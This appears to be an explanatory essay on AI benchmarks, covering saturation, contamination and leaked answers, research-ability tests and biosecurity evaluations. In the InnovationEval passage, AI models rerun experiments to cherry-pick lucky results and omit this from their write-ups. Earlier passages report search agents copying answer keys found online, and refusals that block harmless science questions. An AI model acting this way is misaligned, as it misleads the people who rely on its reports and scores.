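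When Phan and colleagues released Humanity's Last Exam, they forecast that models could exceed 50% by the end of 2025. Grok 4 Heavy did so by August, using tools. But the organisers' first scores all came from runs without tools, and Gemini 3 Pro still scored only 38.3% that way in November. Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools in early April 2026, so the forecast was at most about three months too early. That is close for a forecast made when the best models scored below 10%.

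The 50.7% score is hard to judge because it is so near the threshold that a point or two could decide whether the forecast came true. Some leaderboards also mix scores on the full exam with scores on its text-only questions, which is partly why Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* exists.

Tools added 8 points to Mythos Preview's score and 17 points to DeepSeek's. A model that knows less may have more to gain from looking things up, but the two companies' tools also differ.

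Scores for a single model can differ almost as much. On the leaderboard that Phan and colleagues maintain with Scale AI, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 36.2% in May 2026. *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) gives 46.9% for the same model, also without tools. Testers choose how long a model may reason before it answers, which could account for some of the gap. A rise of ten points from one model to the next therefore means little unless the same tester tested both models in the same way.

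Safeguards can lower a score too, which then partly measures what the developer allows the model to answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 53% on the exam in one run and refused 9% of the questions. If every refusal counted as a wrong answer, it got about 58% of the others right. In its wider set of tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Anthropic's safeguards passed about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, to an older model.

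### Extrapolating to 80%

A straight line through percentages would eventually pass 100%. Forecasters can avoid that by converting each score $p$, written as a fraction, into log-odds:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On a log-odds scale, a score of 50% is zero, and equal steps multiply the odds of a right answer by the same factor. The best score rose from −2.44 (o1's 8.0%) to −0.48 (Gemini 3 Pro's 38.3%) in ten months, a gain of about 2.0. A score of 80% is 1.39 on this scale, a further gain of 1.9. At the same pace, that would take about nine and a half months, and a model would reach 80% around September 2026.

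The line was close at first. It gives 61% for early April 2026, when Mythos Preview scored 56.8%. It gives 78% for mid-August, but Fable 5 scored only 55.5%.

The shortfall doesn't show that models had stopped improving. If the changes in HLE-Verified are right, wrong answer keys cap scores on the text-only part of the exam at between 74% and 80%. Refusals may also have lowered Fable 5's score by a few points. In addition, the August score comes from an outside tester, while the April one is Anthropic's own.

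The starting point is also too low, because o1 was one of the models the organisers used to filter the questions. They did not use o3-mini, which scored 13.4%, and a line that starts from its score reaches 80% in December 2026, three months later than the line from o1.

Log-odds make this problem worse because they magnify small differences near zero. A rise from 4% to 8% counts as much as a rise from 38% to 56%. At scores that low, a few lucky guesses on the multiple-choice questions can change the slope of the line.

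### HLE-Diamond

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 80.2% in November 2026 on HLE-Diamond, a subset of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, 500 of the questions test reasoning and 500 test knowledge. This split helps distinguish faulty reasoning from missing facts, which the full exam's score combines. Models answer each question once, without tools.

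The 80.2% score doesn't confirm the extrapolation, because the subset leaves out 1,500 of the questions the line was based on. Suppose errors in the answer key limit scores on the full exam to 77%. Fable 5's 55.5% would then be 72% of the available marks. On a subset with a correct key, Fable 5 could score in the seventies without any improvement, and only the points above that would reflect progress from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2.

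Artificial Analysis now lists the full exam among its "Legacy Evaluations", along with GPQA Diamond and the first version of CritPt. HLE-Diamond replaces it in the company's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests, and counts for 10% of the score. Tests in which models use tools make up 70% of the index, and most of those tests involve completing a piece of work, such as changing a program. The full exam became a legacy test less than two years after its release, when the best scores were still far below 100%.

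### GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath

GPT-4, the best model in the original GPQA paper, scored 38.8% on Diamond in November 2023, according to Akhtar and colleagues. In the scores they collected about two years later, Grok 4 led with 87.7% and the fifth-best model had 82.9%. By their formula, the gap between those two scores gives a 198-question test a saturation index of about 0.88, which counts as high. Voss reports that three leading models scored between 93.6% and 94.3% in April 2026, a difference of less than two questions.

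FrontierMath looked much harder. Epoch AI found in late 2024 that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved less than 2% of the problems. That December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored just over 25% (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder reported that by mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had scored 88% on Tier 4, the research-level problems, up from below 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 early that year. Corrections to the answer key explain part of the rise, but models still went from solving almost none of the problems to solving most of them in about a year and a half.

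### Which benchmarks saturate?

Akhtar and colleagues, who devised the saturation index, also tried to find out which kinds of benchmark saturate. They started with 190 benchmarks from 61 reports that AI developers published since 2022. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added others to cover neglected types, for a total of 60. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and method of construction.

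Humanity's Last Exam had an index of 0.22, which counts as low. The top five models in their data were 11.4 points apart.

A study of 60 benchmarks found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests, and advises benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the benchmarks were private. About half of all 60 were saturated, so if secrecy halved the rate, we would expect one of the four to be saturated instead of two, and chance could easily produce or hide that difference. A model can also saturate a private test by mastering the subject.

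Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones, which are written by many contributors recruited from the general public. The crowdsourced ones were older, though, so they had had more time to saturate. Akhtar and colleagues report that expert-curated tests were also less saturated than others of similar age, which suggests that expertise helps, but they could not fully separate its effect from that of age. Clear exceptions include MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that they class as expert-curated, which has an index of 0.92.

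Age and size predicted saturation more consistently than any other property. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but a trend that weak could be due to chance. The result for size is partly built into the index, because when two tests have the same gap between models, the larger one gets the lower index value.

Regular updates don't guarantee that a benchmark will stay ahead of the models either. LiveBench, whose makers keep replacing its questions to limit contamination, had an index of 0.99, with the best models clustered around 79%.

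### Five routes for contamination

Contamination can raise a score without any improvement in the ability a test is meant to measure. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five ways for the answer to reach a model:

- The training data include the question itself, perhaps reworded or translated.
- They include the source from which the writer took the question, such as a published case report.
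- They include the outcome of something that was still unknown when the writer asked about it.
- They include so many questions of the same pattern that the model can skip the intended reasoning.
- The model finds the answer during the test.

Keeping the questions private blocks only the first route. If the organisers had kept the hummingbird question secret, a model could still have read the anatomical study behind it. Angulo and colleagues add that prior access is contamination only if it lets the model bypass the ability being tested. Having read the study would therefore be contamination in a test of reasoning, but not in a test of anatomical knowledge, since reading is how one learns the answer.

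### Questions in the training data

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) contains direct evidence of the first route. The researchers tested four base models, which have finished the main stage of training but have not yet learned to behave as assistants. They showed each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted a question as leaked only if the model then wrote another question from the same test, with its options and correct answer, none of which had been in the input.

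Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced about 155 of the 448 questions in the main GPQA set (34.6%) in this way. The other three models reproduced none. When the researchers counted every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first place among the four models to last.

The lower figure understates ERNIE's ability, because it could presumably have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. The count of leaks is probably too low, since a model can remember an answer without reciting the whole question. The 20 benchmarks did not include Humanity's Last Exam. The method also requires a base model that outsiders can run, which rules out the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

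### Answers found during the test

A model with web search can find a benchmark's answer key online. Han, Mankikar and colleagues, who work at Scale AI, ran three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam and checked every source the agents retrieved. For about 3.4% of the questions, an agent found a copy of the exam with answers on Hugging Face, a website where developers share data and models. In one case, the agent compared the key with its own calculation and chose the key's answer.

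The agents did better on these questions than on the rest, which might only mean that these were easier. But when the agents answered the same questions again with Hugging Face blocked, their accuracy fell by approximately 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the effect on the whole exam is only about half a percentage point.

Other websites can leak answers too. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages older than the exam, scores fell again, especially for the agent that searched most thoroughly. Some of the excluded pages may discuss the exam's questions, while others may just be good sources. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face, so the 3.4% may not apply to them. A later study, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), found some leakage on every benchmark it covered.

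Developers have begun to check for copied answers. For Mythos Preview's run with tools, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam. Another Claude model read every transcript for signs that Mythos Preview had found an answer, and Anthropic marked confirmed cases wrong. After improving a similar check for Opus 4.6, Anthropic found three more cases and lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. The copying that developers catch therefore makes little difference to the score, but there is no good estimate of how much they miss.

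### Training on similar questions

A developer can also hire specialists to write questions like those in a benchmark and train a model on them, without showing it the real ones. If the model learns chemistry that way, its higher score reflects real progress, but if it learns only patterns in the exam, such as how trick questions usually work, the score will overstate what it can do elsewhere.

One way to tell the difference is to change the questions slightly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats an experiment on 89 programming tasks whose requirements or starting code other researchers had altered. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved 83.8% of the original tasks but 68.0% of the altered ones. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The drops suggest that both models relied partly on familiarity with the original tasks, although the changes may also have made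 some tasks harder.

Angulo and colleagues recommend that testers choose such changes before scoring, for example new names, different numbers or an irrelevant extra clause, and publish both scores. A writer could do this with CritPt's problem about errors in a quantum computer by changing the number of qubits and working out a new answer. The hummingbird question doesn't allow this, because the number of tendons the bone supports is fixed. For exams full of isolated facts, the only real check is to ask about new facts.

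### Who owns FrontierMath?

Epoch AI kept FrontierMath's problems private to prevent contamination, but OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark, had most of them. Epoch AI did not mention the funding when it announced the benchmark in November 2024. The connection became public in December, when OpenAI announced o3's score of 25%. In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch AI complained in an online post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that contributing mathematicians had not known about the funding.

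According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising, for which OpenAI would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

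Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied to the contractor's post, "We made a mistake in not being more transparent", and explained that the contract had barred Epoch AI from naming its funder until around o3's launch. Many contributors never heard that an AI company was sponsoring the work, though Epoch AI acknowledged that it could have told them that much.

OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems, and it denied having used them to guide o3's development. Outsiders could not verify this. A developer with the solutions can also benefit without training on them, by testing several versions of a model and releasing the one that does best, or by seeing which branches of mathematics need more training data. The 50 problems offer limited protection against this, because a score of 25% on them has a margin of error of 12 percentage points either way.

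Judging by later results, access to the problems probably explains little of the overall rise in FrontierMath scores. Anthropic does not own the problems, yet its Fable 5 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Tier 4 by about 13 points. This does not show how o3 got its 25%, which many people took at the time as a sign of how fast AI was advancing.

### Do hard tests speed up what they measure?

The contractor also argued in the post that, before agreeing to take part, contributors should know that their work might help advance AI. A mathematician who worries about powerful AI might gladly write problems to monitor it but refuse to write them for a company building it.

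The same worry applies to public tests, because developers find it easier to improve an ability they can measure. Hard questions with short, checkable answers are especially useful to them, because a training program can automatically reward the model for getting them right. Such questions are expensive to write because they take experts' time, but a public benchmark provides them for free. It also gives companies a ranking to compete over. If these effects make an ability arrive six months sooner, they reduce the lead time the test was meant to provide.

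Defenders of public tests reply that people who make decisions about AI need to know what it can do. Phan and colleagues gave much the same reason for releasing the exam. Without public tests, developers would still have their own, as OpenAI's purchase of 300 mathematics problems shows, but governments would depend on what the companies chose to disclose.

Nobody knows how much public tests speed up progress, because nobody can observe the same two years without them. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, which is probably few compared with what large developers commission privately. This suggests that the questions themselves added little. The exam may have had more influence as a target, since companies regularly advertise their scores on it.

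Benchmark makers can stop developers from training on the answer key by keeping the answers private, as CritPt's makers do, or by keeping most of the problems private, as Epoch AI does. Policymakers still get the same headline score as they would from a fully public exam. An exclusive deal with one developer can undo much of the benefit.

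## Does a high exam score mean a model can do research?

Phan and colleagues wrote in Humanity's Last Exam that a high score on the benchmark would suggest expert-level ability on closed-ended academic questions. They added that it would not by itself show that a model can do research autonomously, meaning without a person directing the work.

An exam question leaves out most of what a researcher does. Before anyone could write a question about the tendons near a hummingbird's tail, a researcher had to take an interest in the small bones there, obtain and dissect some birds, decide whether a doubtful strand of tissue counted as a tendon, and persuade other anatomists. A model taking the exam only has to give the number of tendons. It can answer correctly without choosing the problem, running an experiment, or deciding whether its own result is good enough to publish.

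Epoch AI's first attempt to list everything that research at an AI company involves has more than sixty tasks in six categories, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current models automate it. Answering exam questions, whose answers somebody already knows, presumably covers little of that list. Several tests in 2026 gave models more of the research to do, from single calculations to whole research papers.

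### Problems with checkable answers

TheoPhysEval, a physics test that Raju coordinated with Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind, is the closest of these to an exam. It has 50 unpublished calculations, many adapted from contributors' own recent papers. A world expert on the exact topic could do a typical one in about a day. The organisers asked for the hardest problems whose answers were easy to check and hard to guess. They kept problems that models could solve; removing them would have lowered the scores.

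One problem concerns the Page time, a quantity used to study how black holes release information. A published paper had solved a similar problem in five dimensions, and the new problem is the four-dimensional version. A solver has to find the paper, rewrite its equations, write a program that solves them without breaking down at the end points, and read off the answer. Raju, who had co-written the paper, needed about a day. Two of the weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer.

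GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run programs, solved 49 of the 50 problems for an average of about $2.30 each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. The organisers had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but the experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected versions.

Each model attempted the full set only once under each set of conditions, and with 50 problems, Astra's true score could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to almost 100%. As with the audits of other benchmarks, the experts may also have missed mistakes that both they and Astra made. Neither point changes the result much. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) had reported that research-level physics problems were "mostly unsolved".

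Models scored lower on a test that marked their reasoning as well as their answers. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked five models to work out the consequences of changing a physical theory's assumptions, and marked the parts of each solution separately. Without reference material, the models fully solved between 19% and 74% of the 43 problems. Access to tools helped most of the models, but conceptual errors and missing arguments remained. The two tests used different problems and perhaps different models, so the marking may explain only part of the gap.

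Mathematicians can also give a model a problem that nobody has solved. This test is more open-ended than TheoPhysEval because it has no answer key and known methods may not be enough to solve the problem. The model has to produce a proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which describes attempts at ten research problems that the mathematicians who posed them had already solved, notes that such arguments are hard to confirm without expert review. A proof written in a language that a computer can check, such as Lean, removes much of that difficulty.

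In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced that a model had solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing problems. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI gave the cost of each success, under $2,000, but not the number of problems on which it had spent as much and failed. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the model succeeded in ten of twelve attempts or ten of a thousand.

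For its much larger release of 6 October, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Retraction Watch counted 722 manuscripts, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems. Retraction Watch also reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release over a sign error.

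A result of 9% is better here than it would be on an exam, because each full solution is a new piece of mathematics and the failures waste little more than computing time, since checking can separate them from the successes. But the 9% doesn't measure ability the way an exam score does. It mixes full solutions with partial progress, and it depends on how hard the 4,000 problems were. It also doesn't measure the ability to choose problems, because people had already stated all of them.

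### Inventing a method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval gives models a research goal and lets them choose the method. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a technique for post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from large amounts of text (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips that run AI, and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it.

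The comparison uses the share of the human technique's gain that the model's technique achieves:

$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{\text{model's technique} - \text{baseline}}{\text{human technique} - \text{baseline}}$$

If the baseline scored 50, the human technique 60 and the model's technique 51.5 (invented figures), the model would have achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. Sol's actual share was 15%. A more generous calculation gives 35%, but Sol's technique made training much slower, and the 15% figure accounts for this by comparing the techniques after similar running times. Epoch AI's figure for Fable 5 is 2%, which is practically no improvement.

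Both models also misjudged or misreported their own work. When they made no progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would sometimes make a useless technique look good. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. An exam graded with an answer key makes this kind of inflation impossible, so it can't detect a tendency towards it.

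Coming up with ideas was not the models' only difficulty. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the paper, rebuilt part of the human technique and got the highest score of the models tested, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5 also fell short, even when Epoch AI gave it the paper's full text.

InnovationEval has so far tested only one invention, a successful one. Researchers also try many techniques that don't work and never publish them. The models' low shares therefore mean that they fell short of a successful human project, which is a higher standard than a typical one.

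### Answering a research question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents with "shadow evaluations". An agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and almost everything else is left to the agent. The researchers who wrote the unpublished paper then review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

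They ran this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data reaching a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 for its own reasoning and further credit for experiments.

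The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix a bug in the software that connected the model to its tools, but that was not a research task. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

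The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, close to the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal would, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their reasoning budget unused.

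The agents also had plenty of warning from another copy of the model, which reviewed their work, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections that human reviewers raised later. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but did not reconsider the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, in contrast to InnovationEval. The agents tended to give up attractive claims too readily.

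Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. NeurIPS rejects most submissions, so a rejection alone would mean little. The reviewers' reasons are better evidence. So is a second attempt at one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, which had nearly all the same faults.

### Professional work in place of questions

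Other tests use ordinary paid work, which is usually less open-ended than research because a client specifies what to make. The Remote Labor Index consists of about 250 projects from the freelancing website Upwork. An agent's score is the share of projects on which human experts judge its work to be at least as good as what a professional delivered. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

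That is a rise from roughly six projects to about a hundred in 13 months, far more than the margin of error of about six points. The index provides little direct evidence about research ability, since freelance clients rarely ask for new scientific findings. It is better evidence that models can finish long projects to a standard a customer would accept.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, tried to match the realism of such projects without needing people to mark the work. They collected projects that more than 250 specialists had already completed, often over days or weeks, and turned them into 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. An agent works on a computer with the software the job requires and hands in a file, such as a spreadsheet, a 3D model or instructions for a machine tool. The team has published 150 tasks and keeps most of the others private.

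A program marks most of the work, usually in two stages. The file must first pass a basic check, called a gate, and the program then measures its quality:

$$\text{score} = g \times q, \qquad g \in \{0, 1\}, \quad 0 \le q \le 1$$

For a machine tool, $g$ is 0 if the cutter's path would make it collide with something, and the agent then scores 0, however accurate the rest of the path is. If the path is safe, $q$ depends on how closely the finished surface would match the design. An agent passes a task only with full marks. When a program can't judge the result, as with a video clip, a model answers narrow yes-or-no questions about it.

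The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of five agents passed. Near-Term has tasks that current agents can partly do, Full-Spectrum has at least one task from every field, and Last-Exam has the hardest tasks. The name before the brackets is the software that lets the model act on the computer.

| Agent | Near-Term (67 tasks) | Full-Spectrum (55 tasks) | Last-Exam (38 tasks) | All distinct tasks |
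|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 38.1% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 24.0% |
| ALE-Claw (GPT-5.5) | 32.8% | 23.6% | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Claude Code (Fable 5) | 34.3% | 20.9% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.8) | 26.9% | 10.9% | 0.0% | 15.8% |
| Grok CLI (Grok 4.3) | 9.0% | 7.3% | 0.0% | 6.6% |

The top three are too close to rank, since the margin of error is about seven points. No agent passed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks. These low scores are partly by design, like the first scores on Humanity's Last Exam. Sun and colleagues describe this tier as the tasks on which most agents score zero. Codex passed none of them but earned an average of 11.2% partial credit.

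Even this test leaves out part of a professional's job, which is deciding what good work looks like. Sun and colleagues would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" as a task, because no program can check whether the result is good. They would accept a request to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the two games' maps and characters.

### Early notice or a separate ability?

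These results fit two accounts of what an exam measures. High exam scores may come before practical ability, in which case a high score today is an early sign of what models will do later. Or exams may measure something separate from research ability, and scores could reach the maximum while that ability stayed low.

A model could score well on an exam and still fail most projects, because a project takes many steps. Suppose a project has $n$ steps, a model gets each one right with probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the project. The chance of success is then $p^n$. With 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 12% of projects, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 82%. If an exam question is like one step, the first model would score about 90% on the exam while failing most projects, and a few more points of accuracy would sharply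 increase the share it completes. For 20-step projects, the rise on the Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 41.3% would require accuracy per step to improve only from about 83% to 96%.

Mathematics fits this account well. OpenAI's o3 scored about 25% on FrontierMath in December 2024, 17 months before the company announced in May 2026 that a model had disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a well-known open problem in geometry. The benchmark's research-level tier would have given much less warning, since Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% on it in early 2026, partly because of errors in the answer key. The lead time therefore depends heavily on which score counts as the warning, and nobody had specified one in advance.

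Results on practical tests of AI research are improving too. According to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the best public models now succeed about half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people to speed up a training program with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result the others reached in eight. So newer models, which also score higher on exams, appear to help people more with at least one research task.

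The failures on open-ended work fit the other account better. In the shadow evaluations, the agents failed at deciding which experiment would settle the question and when to start again. If small slips were ruining long projects, they should have failed at the engineering instead, which had the most steps. Sun and colleagues traced about three-quarters of the failures of Claude Code with Opus 4.7 to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. The strongest agent they tested, Codex with GPT-5.5, scores 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of shorter command-line tasks, but passed only 24% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam.

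Models with high scores can still fall short in real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them lead its index of AI capabilities. In physics, Raju and the other organisers of TheoPhysEval know of no notable breakthrough by an autonomous agent, despite the near-perfect score. In their experience, when a problem proves too hard, agents are poor at finding an easier one that is just as interesting, and the new problems they propose focus on details that a physicist might find dull. The organisers say that they can't quantify this and that others may have had different experiences.

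Kirgis and colleagues tested models older than GPT-6 Astra, which makes it harder to compare the rejections of those models' papers with Astra's 49 correct answers. Running the same shadow evaluations on each new generation would help show which account is right. If exams give early notice, models with very high scores should start getting papers accepted after a year or two. If those models keep making the same errors of judgement, the exams are measuring something else. Kirgis and colleagues plan further runs with newer models, and Epoch AI plans to repeat and expand InnovationEval.

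So far, practical ability has followed exam scores most clearly where a computer or an expert can check the finished work, as with a proof or a faster program. Training may explain this, because developers have no automatic test for whether a research question is well chosen. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations might become such a test, and a reviewer that can tell good research from bad could be used to train models to do better research. These reviewers repeatedly rejected two bad papers that the human experts also rejected, but nobody knows whether they would have accepted a good one.

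## Have expert-written tests warned of dangerous uses in advance?

Humanity's Last Exam can warn of dangerous uses only indirectly, because its organisers banned questions about weapons. A rising score shows that models know more science in general, but someone then has to work out how the models could help a person cause harm. Other researchers have written tests that cover dangerous subjects directly, mainly biology and computer security.

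### Questions close to the danger

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions. Publishing questions and answers about making weapons would help people make them, so the questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind. A question might cover something an attacker would have to learn first, a neighbouring topic, or one component of a larger design. A model that lacks this knowledge probably lacks the dangerous knowledge too.

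Academics and consultants first described how an attacker might use a model at each stage of an attack, then wrote questions that the attacker would run into. The set has 2,225 questions on computer security, 1,520 on biology and 412 on chemistry. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The questions cost more than $200,000 in total, or about $50 each.

The project also tested whether these stand-ins work. The reviewers had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and Li and colleagues tested two models on them. Each model scored about the same on these private questions as on the public ones. That supports the use of stand-ins, although two models are a small sample.

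The table shows the scores at launch, with MMLU scores for comparison. Guessing would yield 25% on each test. Anyone can download Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B.

| Model | Biology | Computer security | Chemistry | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 42.9% | 44.2% | 58.5% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 45.8% | 54.4% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4 | 81.6% | 51.8% | 59.7% | 83.4% |

The biology part of the WMDP benchmark came too late to warn that models would gain the knowledge it tests. In March 2024, even Zephyr-7B, a small model, answered almost two-thirds of its questions correctly. Li and colleagues suggest this was partly because the writers drew many biology questions from freely available papers that were probably in the models' training data.

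According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the long series of steps that a weapon requires. They therefore suggest that a high score should prompt closer examination, for example by biosecurity experts.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Making a biological weapon takes more than factual knowledge, since experiments often fail for reasons that textbooks don't cover. For the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), specialists wrote questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. The test has 279 questions, 172 of which require images, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes tests of a new model. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material.

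According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects all the true ones and no others. Guessing succeeds about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% with ten. Experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues, scored 22.2%.

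Such a low score for experts may seem odd, but the scoring is strict. If an expert judges each of five statements correctly 74% of the time, the chance of getting all five right is:

$$0.74^5 \approx 0.22$$

Some of the experts' mistakes may also be mistakes in the answer key, as with GPQA.

When the test came out in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, about twice the experts' average. It beat 94% of the expert virologists, even though they answered questions in their own specialities. By the same calculation, a model with o3's score would judge about 85% of single statements correctly, compared with the experts' 74%, so o3 had a clear lead but did not know twice as much as the experts.

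The test therefore never recorded leading models approaching expert level, because they had passed that level before the test was available. It could still be useful for revealing an ability that people had not yet measured, but not for forecasting it.

### When a test can't rule danger out

Developers can use a low score to argue that a model is safe to release. Suppose that, before any testing, a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model could give an attacker serious help. A dangerous model would get a low score only 5% of the time, while a harmless one would do so 90% of the time (these are invented figures). If the model gets a low score, the chance that it is dangerous falls to:

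$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.05}{0.10 \times 0.05 + 0.90 \times 0.90} \approx 0.6\%$$

Now suppose models have improved so much that 95% of harmless ones also get a high score. A high score then leaves the chance of danger at 10%, where it started. The developer can no longer use the test as a reason to think the model is safe, though the test hasn't shown that it is dangerous.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. It had not established that the model was capable enough to require them, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. The evidence went beyond exam questions. According to Zhang, Knight and colleagues, one factor was Anthropic's own trials of uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with a model than with ordinary resources such as web search. Novices in those trials showed notable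 uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons. Earlier trials of this kind had only around 8 to 10 participants.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it classified its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which triggered extra safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

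Both decisions were precautionary, and they set a pattern that is hard to reverse. Later models rarely have less knowledge than earlier ones, so a developer that adds safeguards whenever it can't rule out danger will add them to nearly every new leading model. Scores on the old test then no longer affect the decision. The safeguards also affect harmless questions, as they did in Artificial Analysis' tests of Anthropic's models.

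Developers still report these scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, includes the Virology Capabilities Test and a related test on human pathogens that biosecurity experts selected. It places Beam among the highest-scoring models on the virology test but warns that the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish. Beam took only the 107 questions without images, on which experts score 21.1%. With so few questions, the margin of error can be nine or ten percentage points either way.

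### Novices with a model, on paper

A model's test score is a poor measure of how much the model would help someone, because the person has to know what to ask and whether to believe the answer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave biology tests to people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some could use only the web, and others could also use models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

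On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models, which is close to guessing, and 27.7% with them, slightly above the experts' 22.2%. On the pathogen test, novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, compared with 31.0% for experts. Experts still scored higher on a molecular biology test, with 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate across all eight sets of tasks. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the percentage of right answers. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices with models gave roughly three and a half times as many correct answers.

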